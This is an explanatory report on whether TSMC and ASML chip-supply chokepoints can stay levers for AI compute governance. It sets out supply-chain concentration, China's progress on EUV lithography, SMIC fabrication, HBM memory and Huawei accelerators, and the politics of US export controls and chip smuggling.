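# Will the TSMC and ASML semiconductor chokepoints remain durable levers for AI governance?

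## What are the chip chokepoints, and why might they make AI governable?

Developers train and run large AI models on AI accelerators, chips built for the enormous amount of arithmetic these models require. Very few companies can do the hardest steps in making these chips. ASML, a Dutch firm, builds the machines that print the finest circuit patterns. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) uses those machines to make most of the processors, then joins them to memory from three other firms. Steps like these are chokepoints because so few suppliers control them that a buyer who loses access has no good substitute.

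Many researchers and officials see the chokepoints as a way to govern AI. Software and data are easy to copy across borders, but chips are physical objects, each with a manufacturer and a location. Governments with influence over the few suppliers could keep chips from a rival, track chips to learn who is training large models, or check that countries are complying with a treaty. Specialists call this compute governance, where "compute" means the computing power used to train and run AI models. The industry didn't become concentrated for this purpose, and China is working with heavy state support to end its dependence on these suppliers. If it succeeds, governments would lose some of these uses but might keep others.

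### From design file to accelerator

An accelerator begins as a design, usually one of Nvidia's. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, put the leading firm's share of accelerators at 86 percent. Nvidia's engineers lay out tens of billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, using specialized software mostly from three firms (Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens). Nvidia owns no chip factories, so it sends the finished design to TSMC to manufacture.

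A chip factory builds chips in layers on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. For each layer, machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, project a pattern onto it, etch the pattern into the material underneath, and deposit new material. They repeat this dozens of times. The projection step, called lithography, limits how small the circuits can be, because drawing finer lines requires shorter wavelengths of light. The most advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5. A factory without EUV can approach the same fineness by multipatterning, which splits one fine layer into several coarser exposures. Each extra exposure takes time and tends to lower the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work.

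Only ASML sells EUV machines, partly because they are so hard to build. Farrell (2026), in *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot*, quotes Gideon Lewis-Kraus's description of the light source in the *New Yorker*. Lasers strike droplets of molten tin sixty thousand times a second, turning the tin into a plasma far hotter than the surface of the sun. Mirrors gather the light, and a nanometer of stray tin would ruin them. Low, Turner and Dean (2026), in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, count more than 100,000 components in each machine and 5,100 companies in ASML's supplier network. A competitor would have to reproduce much of that network as well as the machine.

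A leading chipmaker must not only own the machines but also keep every layer within tolerance across thousands of wafers. TSMC dominates this work. Akimitsu places 92 percent of leading-edge logic (processors, as opposed to memory) in Taiwan, but that figure comes from a 2021 study. More recently, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts TSMC's share of the most advanced logic for AI chips at around 90 percent, which includes whatever TSMC makes outside Taiwan. Most AI chips are made with versions of TSMC's five-nanometer process, which Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants support.

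High-bandwidth memory (HBM) keeps a fast processor from waiting for data by stacking memory chips on top of one another, right beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States hold the entire market. The last difficult step is advanced packaging, in which a factory mounts the processor and HBM together on a base with very dense wiring, so that they work as one device. TSMC's version is called CoWoS. A shortage at any one of these steps holds up the finished accelerator.

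### How narrow the steps are

Akimitsu scores every layer on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which American competition authorities use to judge mergers. The index is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' market shares, multiplied by 10,000. A market with a single supplier scores 10,000, and one with four equal suppliers scores 2,500. American agencies treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. TSMC's 90 percent share of packaging gives 0.9 × 0.9 × 10,000, or 8,100. Akimitsu leaves out the small suppliers that share the remainder, so the scores are, if anything, slightly low.

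| Layer (July 2026) | Leading share | Score |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML, 100% | 10,000 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| HBM | SK Hynix, about 57% | 4,174 |
| Chip design software | top three firms, 74% | 2,030 |
| Cloud computing | top three firms, 63% | 1,410 |
| Use of frontier AI models | top firm, 19% | about 1,150 |

AI developers get most of the attention from competition regulators, but they are the least concentrated part of the business. However, the usage figure is only a proxy and comes from a single platform that routes requests to models.

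The score omits much that matters for governance. HBM looks like the least concentrated of the three hardware chokepoints, with the equivalent of 2.4 equal-sized firms, but all three suppliers are headquartered in South Korea or the United States, so those two governments could cut off supply by acting together. A high score also doesn't necessarily mean that a supplier can do much damage by raising its price. Akimitsu calculates that a 1 percent rise in an input's price raises the cost of the product by only 1 percent times the input's share of that cost. If that share is tiny, even a steep price rise hardly matters, and the harm comes from losing access to the input.

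### The argument that this gives someone power

The historian Chris Miller made the best-known version of this argument in the 2022 book *Chip War*. Miller argues that control over computing power has long shaped military and economic advantage, and that this control now runs through a handful of firms, above all TSMC and ASML, that no rival can quickly copy. Regan (2026), in *Chips and Chokepoints*, reports a February 2026 lecture in which Miller said that no country can make even a moderately advanced chip alone and that China holds only a small portion of the supply chain. Miller also argued that without export controls China might already be a global leader in AI, though this counterfactual cannot be tested. In *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*, Miller writes that six years of restrictions have given the United States a commanding lead in key dimensions of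 the competition, but that it is uncertain whether their impact will persist.

In 2021, Saif Khan and co-authors at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) mapped the strategic chokepoints in the chip supply chain. They argued that the United States and allied democracies hold the advantage at the steps China most needs, and can therefore jointly shape how far China advances. Akimitsu still draws on the CSET work for ASML's monopoly and Taiwan's share of fabrication.

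The United States does not control these chokepoints alone. In the lecture that Regan reports, Miller showed that even the United States, which has the largest overall share of the industry, relies on Europe, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China for critical parts of the supply chain. An American president who wants to use the EUV chokepoint, for example, needs the Dutch government's cooperation. China also has its own chokepoints. It produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal that some chips need, which gives gallium a score of 9,804 on Akimitsu's scale. China has already restricted exports.

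Miller and CSET are concerned with power over a rival. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) ask more generally which inputs to an AI system a government can control. They compare compute with data, algorithms and skilled people, and find that compute has four properties that make it governable.

- It is detectable. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips in a large data center that draws a great deal of power.
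- It is excludable. A seller can withhold a chip, whereas nobody can easily take back an algorithm or a dataset once others have a copy.
- It is quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and look up how fast they are.
- Its supply chain is concentrated, which strengthens the other three, because a regulator has few places to look and few firms to deal with.

Compute is the only input they rate "high" on all four. The ratings are the authors' judgments, not measurements, but the contrast with software is hard to dispute. They expect three benefits: governments could see who is developing what, steer computing power toward some uses and away from others, and enforce rules.

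The lever would weaken even if the chip supply chain stayed as narrow as it is now, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Sastry and colleagues also list this among the things that could go wrong. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of a threefold reduction each year. At that pace, a result that takes 1,000 chips today would take about four in five years.

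### Denial can fail before the monopoly does

The chokepoints can be used for denial or for verification. Denial means keeping chips or chipmaking tools from a rival. Verification means checking that the parties to an AI agreement keep it, for example by tracking chips from factory to data center. Denial works only while the rival has no adequate alternative supply. Once China can make enough good accelerators with its own tools, a Dutch or Taiwanese refusal to sell will have little effect on it.

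A partial replacement may be enough to weaken this leverage. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models how much a country loses when a great power cuts off the inputs it controls, and finds that leverage grows disproportionately as control nears 100 percent.

A simplified version of their calculation goes as follows. A country buys some input from several suppliers whose products are imperfect substitutes. Call w the share of its spending that goes to suppliers under the great power's control. Call e the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch when relative prices change. In the standard trade model the cost of the input depends on a sum with one term per supplier, each in proportion to that supplier's share of spending, and the whole sum carries the exponent −1/(e − 1). Remove the controlled suppliers and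 the sum shrinks to 1 − w of its former size. The cost of the input therefore rises by the factor

(1 − w)^(−1/(e − 1)).

If e = 5, losing half of supply multiplies the cost by about 1.2, losing 85 percent by 1.6, and losing 95 percent by 2.1. At 100 percent, no finite price clears the market. The same arithmetic means that a country building its own alternative benefits most from its early progress. Going from 1 percent of supply to 10 percent lowers the factor from 3.2 to 1.8, while the next ten points lower it only to 1.5.

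The value of e matters as much as the share. Clayton and colleagues set it at 6 for goods and 1.78 for financial services, where alternatives are poor. When e is 1.78, losing 95 percent of supply multiplies the cost by about 47, and losing 85 percent multiplies it by about 11. The value for EUV machines is probably closer to 1.78 than to 6, at least for some years.

These estimates are for whole economies, not for chips. They use trade and production data for 2019 and assume that buyers have had time to rearrange their purchases and that the remaining suppliers do not raise prices. The full model also separates home production from imports, while the example groups all suppliers together. Because new chipmaking capacity takes years to build, the first effect of a cutoff would be much worse than the formula suggests. Quality also matters, since suppliers with ten percent of the market are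 a weaker alternative if their accelerators are inferior.

Worldwide concentration scores don't show how exposed a target country is, because that depends on a supplier's share of what the country can buy or make. If a Chinese supplier took 10 percent of the world's chip packaging market and sold all of its output in China, TSMC's score would barely change, but China's exposure might drop a great deal.

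In *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026), the same three economists argue that Russia's work on domestic and China-linked payment systems after 2014 helps explain why the 2022 sanctions had a somewhat muted effect. They also used language models to read companies' earnings calls and analyst reports, and found that Chinese firms responded to American chip controls by increasing domestic research and development. Cutting off a country's access therefore gives it a reason to build substitutes that would make the restrictions ineffective. The economists advise a dominant power to commit credibly to limited use of its leverage, so that others have less reason to reduce their dependence on it. Farrell is more pessimistic and sees a security dilemma, in which each government's effort to collect chokepoints makes the others feel threatened and respond in kind.

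### Verification needs inspectors more than a monopoly

For verification, inspectors need to know how many accelerators each factory makes and where the chips go, but they don't need to cut off anyone's supply. They can track this if the factories are few, hard to hide and open to inspection.

The most detailed plan of this kind is a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence until it is safe. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach the banned size, so clusters too small to be monitored should be too slow to matter, given today's algorithms.

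The article on chip production requires monitoring from the factories that make logic chips and HBM, through packaging, testing and assembly, until a declared data center installs each accelerator. A plant that inspectors cannot monitor has to stop making AI chips. Members may sell chips to one another with a presumption of approval, but sales of chipmaking equipment need the consent of both the United States and China. The rule for equipment is stricter because factories last much longer than accelerators, which last a few years, and the drafters worry that a country could join, build up an industry and then withdraw. Taiwan's status would complicate any treaty. The drafters point to nuclear inspections as a precedent, since Taiwan admits international inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the United States even though it is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

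Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a Chinese chip supply chain is emerging but still think monitoring is quite feasible. That seems right if China is a party to the agreement, its plants are few and inspectors can enter them. Inspectors could then monitor Chinese factories even if those factories made enough chips that other countries could no longer cut off China's supply.

As long as every EUV machine comes from ASML, the company's sales records show how many exist and who bought them. Once China builds its own, inspectors must count machines at the Chinese toolmaker as well, and a secret plant becomes easier to equip. The draft appeals to hesitant states partly because members can get chips while outsiders face a presumption of refusal, and China would gain less from that offer if it had its own supply. Verification can work without denial once an agreement exists, but reaching the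 agreement may still require it.

Factory monitoring also does not cover accelerators already sold. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) judges new production considerably easier to track than existing stock, and therefore calls the narrow supply chain a governance asset that states should preserve. Barnett recommends export controls on chipmaking equipment or, at a minimum, letting it spread only to places likely to accept a future verification regime.

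The goals of denial and verification can conflict. For a country outside any agreement, equipment controls are a form of denial, and Sastry and colleagues list decoupling, the building of a separate supply chain, among the risks of compute governance. Controls help verification if they delay a separate chain by many years, but hurt it if they mainly bring that chain forward and make Beijing more secretive about it. Barnett's argument depends on the delay being the larger effect.

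The time needed to develop and deploy monitoring hardware adds to the urgency. A treaty that still allowed ordinary AI use would need a way to tell what accelerators are computing, which counting them does not reveal. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI and found that those most useful for treaties are the least mature. For meters built into the chip, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years of development, then four more years before enough chips have them. The few firms that would have to build in the meters must therefore keep making most of the world's accelerators for another five and a half to eight years.

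## How close is China to making its own advanced AI chips at scale?

China already makes AI accelerators, but far fewer than Nvidia sells. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will produce 1.5 million in 2026, with less than 4 percent of the total computing power of the chips Nvidia will ship. Even that output depends partly on foreign memory and on processors made by TSMC. Memory is the most severe shortage in 2026. Lithography will probably matter more than memory around 2028, because Huawei can't match the speed of Nvidia's newer chips without EUV machines.

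### EUV: a light source is not yet a machine

An EUV machine has to make light, carry it to the wafer and position the wafer precisely. The light comes from laser-heated tin plasma. Air and glass absorb it, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Some mirrors direct the light onto a mask, a patterned mirror that holds the design for one layer of the chip, and others shrink the pattern and project it onto the wafer. Even a very good EUV mirror reflects only about 70 percent of the light, so about 3 percent remains after ten reflections (0.7^10). A moving stage sweeps the wafer under the beam and aligns each new layer with the ones below it, with an error of at most a few nanometers.

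In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a Shanghai startup founded in 2024, showed a prototype of only the EUV light source. Tom's Hardware, in *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, reported that it produces just over 15 watts, uses 90 percent domestic components and is three to five years from commercial use. The evidence is thin because, according to EconoTimes (2026), in *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai*, the power figure comes from the company's product page and the timeline from staff at the exhibition.

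ASML was using 250-watt sources in 2018, according to *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (HardverFokusz.hu, 2026), and is now working toward 1,000 watts (Shilov, 2026, *ASML snubs Elon Musk-backed particle accelerator chipmaking tech*). Each patch of film needs a fixed dose of light, so an exposure takes about 17 times as long with a 15-watt source as with a 250-watt one. Langdao's drive laser has 1,000 watts of power and converts a little over 2 percent of it into EUV. At 2 percent, a 250-watt source would need a laser of at least 12,500 watts, with much more heat and tin debris to control. Langdao lists 100 hours of continuous operation, about four days, whereas chip factories run all year. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) names power and long-term stability as the main hurdles.

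Reuters (2025), in *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power*, reported that a team of former ASML engineers completed a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen in early 2025. It fills nearly an entire factory floor, while ASML's machines are about the size of a school bus. The prototype was producing EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The main obstacle was the optics. Zeiss, the German firm that supplies ASML, takes months to make its mirrors, and the Chinese team has struggled to obtain anything comparable. The team salvages other parts from old ASML machines or buys them second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries, which is workable for one machine but would be a poor way to build fifty.

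The government wants working chips from this prototype by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, said in April 2025 that China would need "many, many years". *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) quotes Korean experts who doubt that China can develop a viable machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that Beijing publicizes prototypes partly to convince Washington that its restrictions are pointless. Another, Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University, points out that state-backed projects are under pressure to show results. Those are good reasons to discount Langdao's exhibition, but they apply less to the Shenzhen machine, which China kept secret.

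These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because years separate a first working chip from a machine that a factory can rely on. ASML built a working prototype in 2001 and told Reuters that it took until 2019 to produce the first commercial chips. At twice that speed, China would go from its 2025 prototype to commercial production in about 2034. China might move faster still. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer now at the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Reuters that the technology is feasible and that China isn't starting from zero, because commercial EUV already exists. But China can't choose freely among the world's suppliers, as ASML could. China could plausibly make a demonstration chip by 2028 or 2030, but it seems unlikely to produce useful volumes before the early to mid-2030s.

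### How far DUV has taken SMIC

Until then, China's leading contract chipmaker, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), must rely on DUV and multipatterning. It has gone further with them than many expected. TechInsights (2025), in *SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, took apart a Huawei phone and found a processor made with N+3, a new SMIC process that extends its 7-nanometer technology. N+3 fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, according to a SemiAnalysis teardown that Tom's Hardware reported. The TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin accelerators fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process, N+4, to be only 20 percent denser than N+3, and TSMC to keep roughly a twofold lead in density through 2030.

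Multipatterning lowers the yield by adding steps that can fail. Suppose a chip works only if every critical step succeeds, and each step succeeds 99 percent of the time. With 30 such steps, the yield is 0.99^30, or 74 percent. If multipatterning raises the number to 60, the yield falls to 55 percent. At 98 percent per step, 60 steps yield only 30 percent. According to a post on the industry forum SemiWiki, *China's largest foundry SMIC to start full-scale 5nm operation next year*, the Korean press expected SMIC's 5-nanometer process to have a 30 percent yield and a price 50 percent above TSMC's. SMIC doesn't publish its yields, so such figures are rough. Tom's Hardware concluded from the phone processor that SMIC can still raise density, but at rapidly rising cost.

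SMIC also depends on ASML for most of its advanced DUV machines, and China is trying to replace those too. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, July 2026) reports that Chinese production of immersion DUV machines has begun, with limited commercial deployment to follow. SMIC is testing one from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai toolmaker at the center of a national effort that Huawei finances and coordinates. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that this machine uses Zeiss projection lenses, but Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If both accounts are right, Yuliangsheng must have obtained the lenses indirectly, which may be enough for test machines but hardly for mass production. Ahn is also skeptical because China announced a machine using the same kind of light several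 years ago, and Ahn has yet to hear of a factory using it in mass production.

### Memory and packaging

Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of HBM from abroad before American controls on it took effect. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. After that, China's accelerator makers will depend on smuggled memory and on two domestic producers, CXMT and the much smaller XMC, whose technology is about two generations behind the leaders'. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's estimates that CXMT will start 30,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a year earlier, and 100,000 a month by the end of 2028.

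Starting wafers for HBM is easier than finishing working stacks. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year*, wrote in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, even though Huawei was shipping accelerators with HBM from a source it did not name. CXMT can at least afford to keep investing in HBM production lines. Its third-quarter revenue was 613 percent higher than a year earlier, according to Zhang (2026), in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*. Much of the increase came from high prices for ordinary memory during a worldwide shortage, which also give CXMT a reason to keep using its wafers for ordinary memory instead of HBM.

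Huawei has designed around the HBM shortage. Its main accelerator for 2026, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same processor. The 950PR probably uses a cheaper, slower kind of memory that CXMT already makes in quantity, and moves 1.6 terabytes of data a second. The 950DT uses HBM and moves 4 terabytes a second. Huawei intends the PR for processing prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic but less data traffic, and saves HBM for generating answers.

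China is stronger in packaging. Firms such as JCET and Tongfu have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades, and the export controls don't cover most of the equipment for bonding one chip on top of another. Huawei needs that skill because it plans to quadruple performance between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970 in 2028, while the N+4 process increases density by only 20 percent. Most of the remaining gain has to come from putting more silicon in each package.

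In the longer term, Huawei wants to stack processors vertically, a method it calls LogicFolding. It is starting with phone chips and does not plan a stacked Ascend AI chip until 2030. Large chips are harder to stack because each one is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI calculates that at a defect rate that leaves 70 percent of small phone chips working, about half of two-chip stacks of those phone chips would work, but only about 1 percent of stacks made from the largest AI processors would. Nvidia's Feynman generation should have stacked processors in 2028, made on a much denser process.

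### From wafers to total compute

The Ascend 950 contains two dies, or separate pieces of silicon, of about 400 square millimeters each. A standard 300-millimeter wafer has room for about 143 of them, allowing for waste at the edge. If 70 percent of 137-square-millimeter phone chips work, the same defect rate gives the larger dies a yield of 0.7^(400/137), or 35 percent. That leaves 50 good dies per wafer, enough for 25 accelerators, or 20 if packaging succeeds 80 percent of the time, as Epoch AI assumes. Each accelerator performs about half as many operations per second as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, so one wafer produces the equivalent of roughly ten H100s.

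Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026. At 20 chips per wafer, that would take about 4,500 wafers a month, or 7,800 if only 20 percent of the dies worked. In 2025 SemiAnalysis put SMIC's advanced capacity for 2026 at 60,000 wafers a month. *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), TrendForce's summary of a *Nikkei* report, puts China's current output at fewer than 20,000. Huawei's needs probably fit within either figure.

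The supply of memory is much tighter. Epoch AI estimates that the 950s come to about 540,000 H100 equivalents and that the older Ascend 910C makes up the rest of Huawei's output.

| Accelerator | Memory | Units, 2026 | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
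| Ascend 910C | foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Nvidia will make 5.9 million accelerators worth 23 million H100 equivalents, about 26 times as much compute. Accelerators with Chinese HBM come to about half of 1 percent of Nvidia's total compute. Even that estimate may be too high, because 240,000 of them need almost a million working HBM stacks, and Downing reports that no Chinese maker has reached volume production.

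Many of the 910Cs also contain foreign processors. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that Huawei obtained about 3 million dies from TSMC through a Chinese proxy company, with computing power equal to roughly 1 million H100s. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up this one-time supply in 2026. Huawei's recent output therefore doesn't show how much China can make alone. Huawei also reduced the die size from 665 square millimeters in the 910C to 400 in the 950, probably because SMIC's yield on large dies is too low.

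SMIC's capacity is limited too, and Huawei has to share it. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) calls this capacity a more immediate constraint on replacing Nvidia than the ability to design chips. Cambricon, Huawei's main domestic rival, wants to make 500,000 accelerators in 2026, but Tom's Hardware notes that it must compete for wafers with Huawei's accelerators and phones. Smaller designers may therefore run out of wafers while Huawei runs out of memory. Even if Huawei had unlimited HBM and 20,000 wafers a month, the same arithmetic gives only 4.8 million accelerators a year, or about 10 percent of Nvidia's compute.

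These totals describe theoretical performance. The real gap is probably wider than 26 to 1, because Huawei's software is less mature and its accelerators spend more time idle. Huawei partly makes up for slow chips by linking many of them. One of its systems joins 384 accelerators, but Tom's Hardware reports that it draws nearly four times the power of a comparable Nvidia installation.

### State money and captive customers

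China's top leaders direct the search for substitutes for foreign chip technology. Ding Xuexiang, a confidant of Xi Jinping, heads the Communist Party commission in charge of China's chip strategy. He also leads the group that approves chip mergers and sends research money to "bottleneck technologies", according to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Chinese recruiters have offered specialists working abroad signing bonuses starting at $420,000 to $700,000. Huawei founder Ren Zhengfei leads a network of more than 2,000 companies that aims for over 70 percent self-sufficiency across the chip supply chain by 2028, as CSIS reported in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

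Beijing also helps supply SMIC with customers by pressing for domestic vendors to cover up to 80 percent of Chinese demand for AI chips. TrendForce expected them to reach about half of the high-end market in 2026, and *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) describes Nvidia in retreat there. A commercial foundry with a 30 percent yield would soon lose its customers, but SMIC's customers have few alternatives, and their orders fund its production while it gains experience. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), another *Global Times* article, reports that 91 percent of the company's third-quarter revenue came from China. The Al Habtoor Research Centre argues that Western analysts underestimated how much inefficiency a state-directed economy will tolerate for a strategic goal.

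Money and guaranteed demand work best where China already has the technology and needs more of it. The *Nikkei* report gives a target of 100,000 advanced wafers a month within one to two years, and some of its sources mention another 500,000 by 2030. The first target is ambitious, and the second would require so many more DUV machines that it seems out of reach unless domestic toolmakers solve their lens problem. A second foundry group, Hua Hong, has reportedly begun 7-nanometer production, but heise online expects only several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026 (*China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*). *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in September Huawei brought forward the training version of its Ascend 960 by three quarters, but conceded at the same event that supply cannot keep up.

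### The gap in 2028 and 2030

If Huawei could use only Chinese HBM, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 and 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte, giving it nearly 200 times as much total compute. By 2028, CXMT's expansion should cut the memory ratio to 11, but Nvidia's faster chips should raise the compute-per-gigabyte ratio to 9, leaving a total gap of about 100 to 1. China's memory shortage would have eased, but its reliance on DUV lithography would limit the performance of its chips.

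An earlier estimate for the Council on Foreign Relations, from December 2025, counted accelerators from all sources and assumed that Huawei would make 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. It still projected that Huawei's total compute would fall from 4 percent of Nvidia's to 2 percent. Both forecasts assume that Nvidia will continue to improve as planned. They also compare peak arithmetic speed, a measure that is unfavorable to Huawei. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which memory can move data, often matters more for running a finished model. Epoch AI projects that the total memory bandwidth of Huawei's chips made with Chinese HBM will rise from 1.4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2 percent in 2028.

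Epoch AI also considered a deliberately optimistic case for 2030, in which China makes 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents a year, which is at most 18 percent of what Nvidia is expected to produce in 2028 but more than half of what Nvidia makes now.

Even a small share of Nvidia's output can be a large amount of compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty limits the size of training runs. Ten thousand H100 equivalents, little more than 1 percent of Huawei's production in 2026, could in principle reach that limit in just over a day. Denial can probably keep China far behind in total compute until 2030, but it can no longer keep Chinese developers below a limit that low.

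## Have export controls worked, and will governments keep them?

Export controls have kept China short of computing power, but its best AI models are still not far behind American ones. Political support for the controls is uneven. The Trump administration relaxed limits on Nvidia's chips in 2025 and early 2026, while Congress moved toward stricter ones. By December 4, 2026, leaders in both chambers had agreed to put three export-control bills into the annual defense act, which Congress had not yet passed.

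### Four years of American policy

On October 7, 2022, the Biden administration barred sales to China of the fastest AI accelerators and the tools needed to make advanced chips. The chip rule applied only to accelerators that were both very fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia therefore made the H800, an H100 with slower links, and sold it to China legally. A year later the Commerce Department dropped the link-speed criterion, so the rule covered the H800 too. Nvidia then designed the H20, which is much slower at arithmetic but has plenty of memory. In December 2024 the department added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment to the controls.

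Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over goods that foreign companies make with American technology. TSMC's factories use American tools, and ASML's machines contain American parts, so both firms are exposed to the rule. But the United States mostly relied on persuasion to restrict lithography exports. The Dutch government has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, and in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan adopted their own controls on other advanced equipment.

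The second Trump administration changed direction repeatedly. In April 2025 it stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and in July it agreed to allow them again. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200 if the government received 25 percent of the proceeds. A Commerce Department rule in January 2026 replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case licensing and capped shipments to China at half the volume sold to American customers. The H200 scores 15,832 on the department's measure of performance, 6.7 times the H20's 2,368. The measure multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation.

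ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that the US updated the controls every year until December 2024 but has made no substantive updates under Trump. Yet the policy of licensing H200 sales to China has not brought Nvidia lasting business. *الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين* (2026), an article in the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah, reports that Nvidia has stopped its licensed H200 sales and told investors to expect no revenue from China. In the three months to October, Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips there.

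### Sell to China, or deny it chips?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that the United States benefits most when the world builds its AI on American technology. Most AI developers write software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving it to another company's chips is expensive. If Chinese developers stay on CUDA, Huawei has fewer users to find bugs in its software and write tools for it. A ban on chip sales to China pushes those developers to Huawei and gives it a protected home market. In May 2025 Huang called the export controls a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from about 95 percent to 50 percent in four years.

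David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made a similar case for selling the H20, arguing that Huawei would use the revenue from an uncontested Chinese market to expand and then compete abroad. Some of this thinking remains in the administration. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions (ABC News, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026).

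Gregory Allen, a chip policy specialist at CSIS, doubts that selling American chips to China can keep it dependent on them. Allen traces Beijing's drive for self-sufficiency to 2018, when Washington cut off the Chinese telecom company ZTE, four years before the main chip controls. On this view, China will buy American chips only until it can replace them, and will use them in the meantime to build better AI. Allen blames many of the controls' failures on loopholes and late enforcement, which let Chinese firms stockpile chips and equipment. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, puts more emphasis on chipmaking tools. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), he argues that without foreign tools China probably could not make its own advanced chips for years.

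For now the evidence favors the hawks on this point. Sacks's argument works only if Nvidia's sales take orders away from Huawei, but Huawei can't make enough accelerators to meet demand. An H200 sold to China therefore mostly adds to the country's compute. The H200 matches the H100 in arithmetic speed, so about 880,000 H200s would match the total computing power of the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. Beijing can also refuse to become dependent on Nvidia. After Washington allowed H20 sales to resume in 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip.

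Huang's argument would be stronger in a few years if Huawei solved its memory and yield problems. Huawei's sales would then depend more on what customers preferred, and developers' attachment to CUDA could matter a lot.

### Smuggled chips and rented ones

In May 2025, Jensen Huang said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting Nvidia's AI chips. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee the opposite. Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Huang now believes smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintains that the company has obeyed the law.

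Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer. Huang had not disclosed a relationship with one of its former executives, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). American intelligence officials reportedly suspect this person of ties to Chinese intelligence, which Huang disputes. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he denied having believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips, promised to cooperate with investigators, and conceded that no company can stop smuggling alone. Some senators accused Huang of lying about sales to China (CBS News, *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026).

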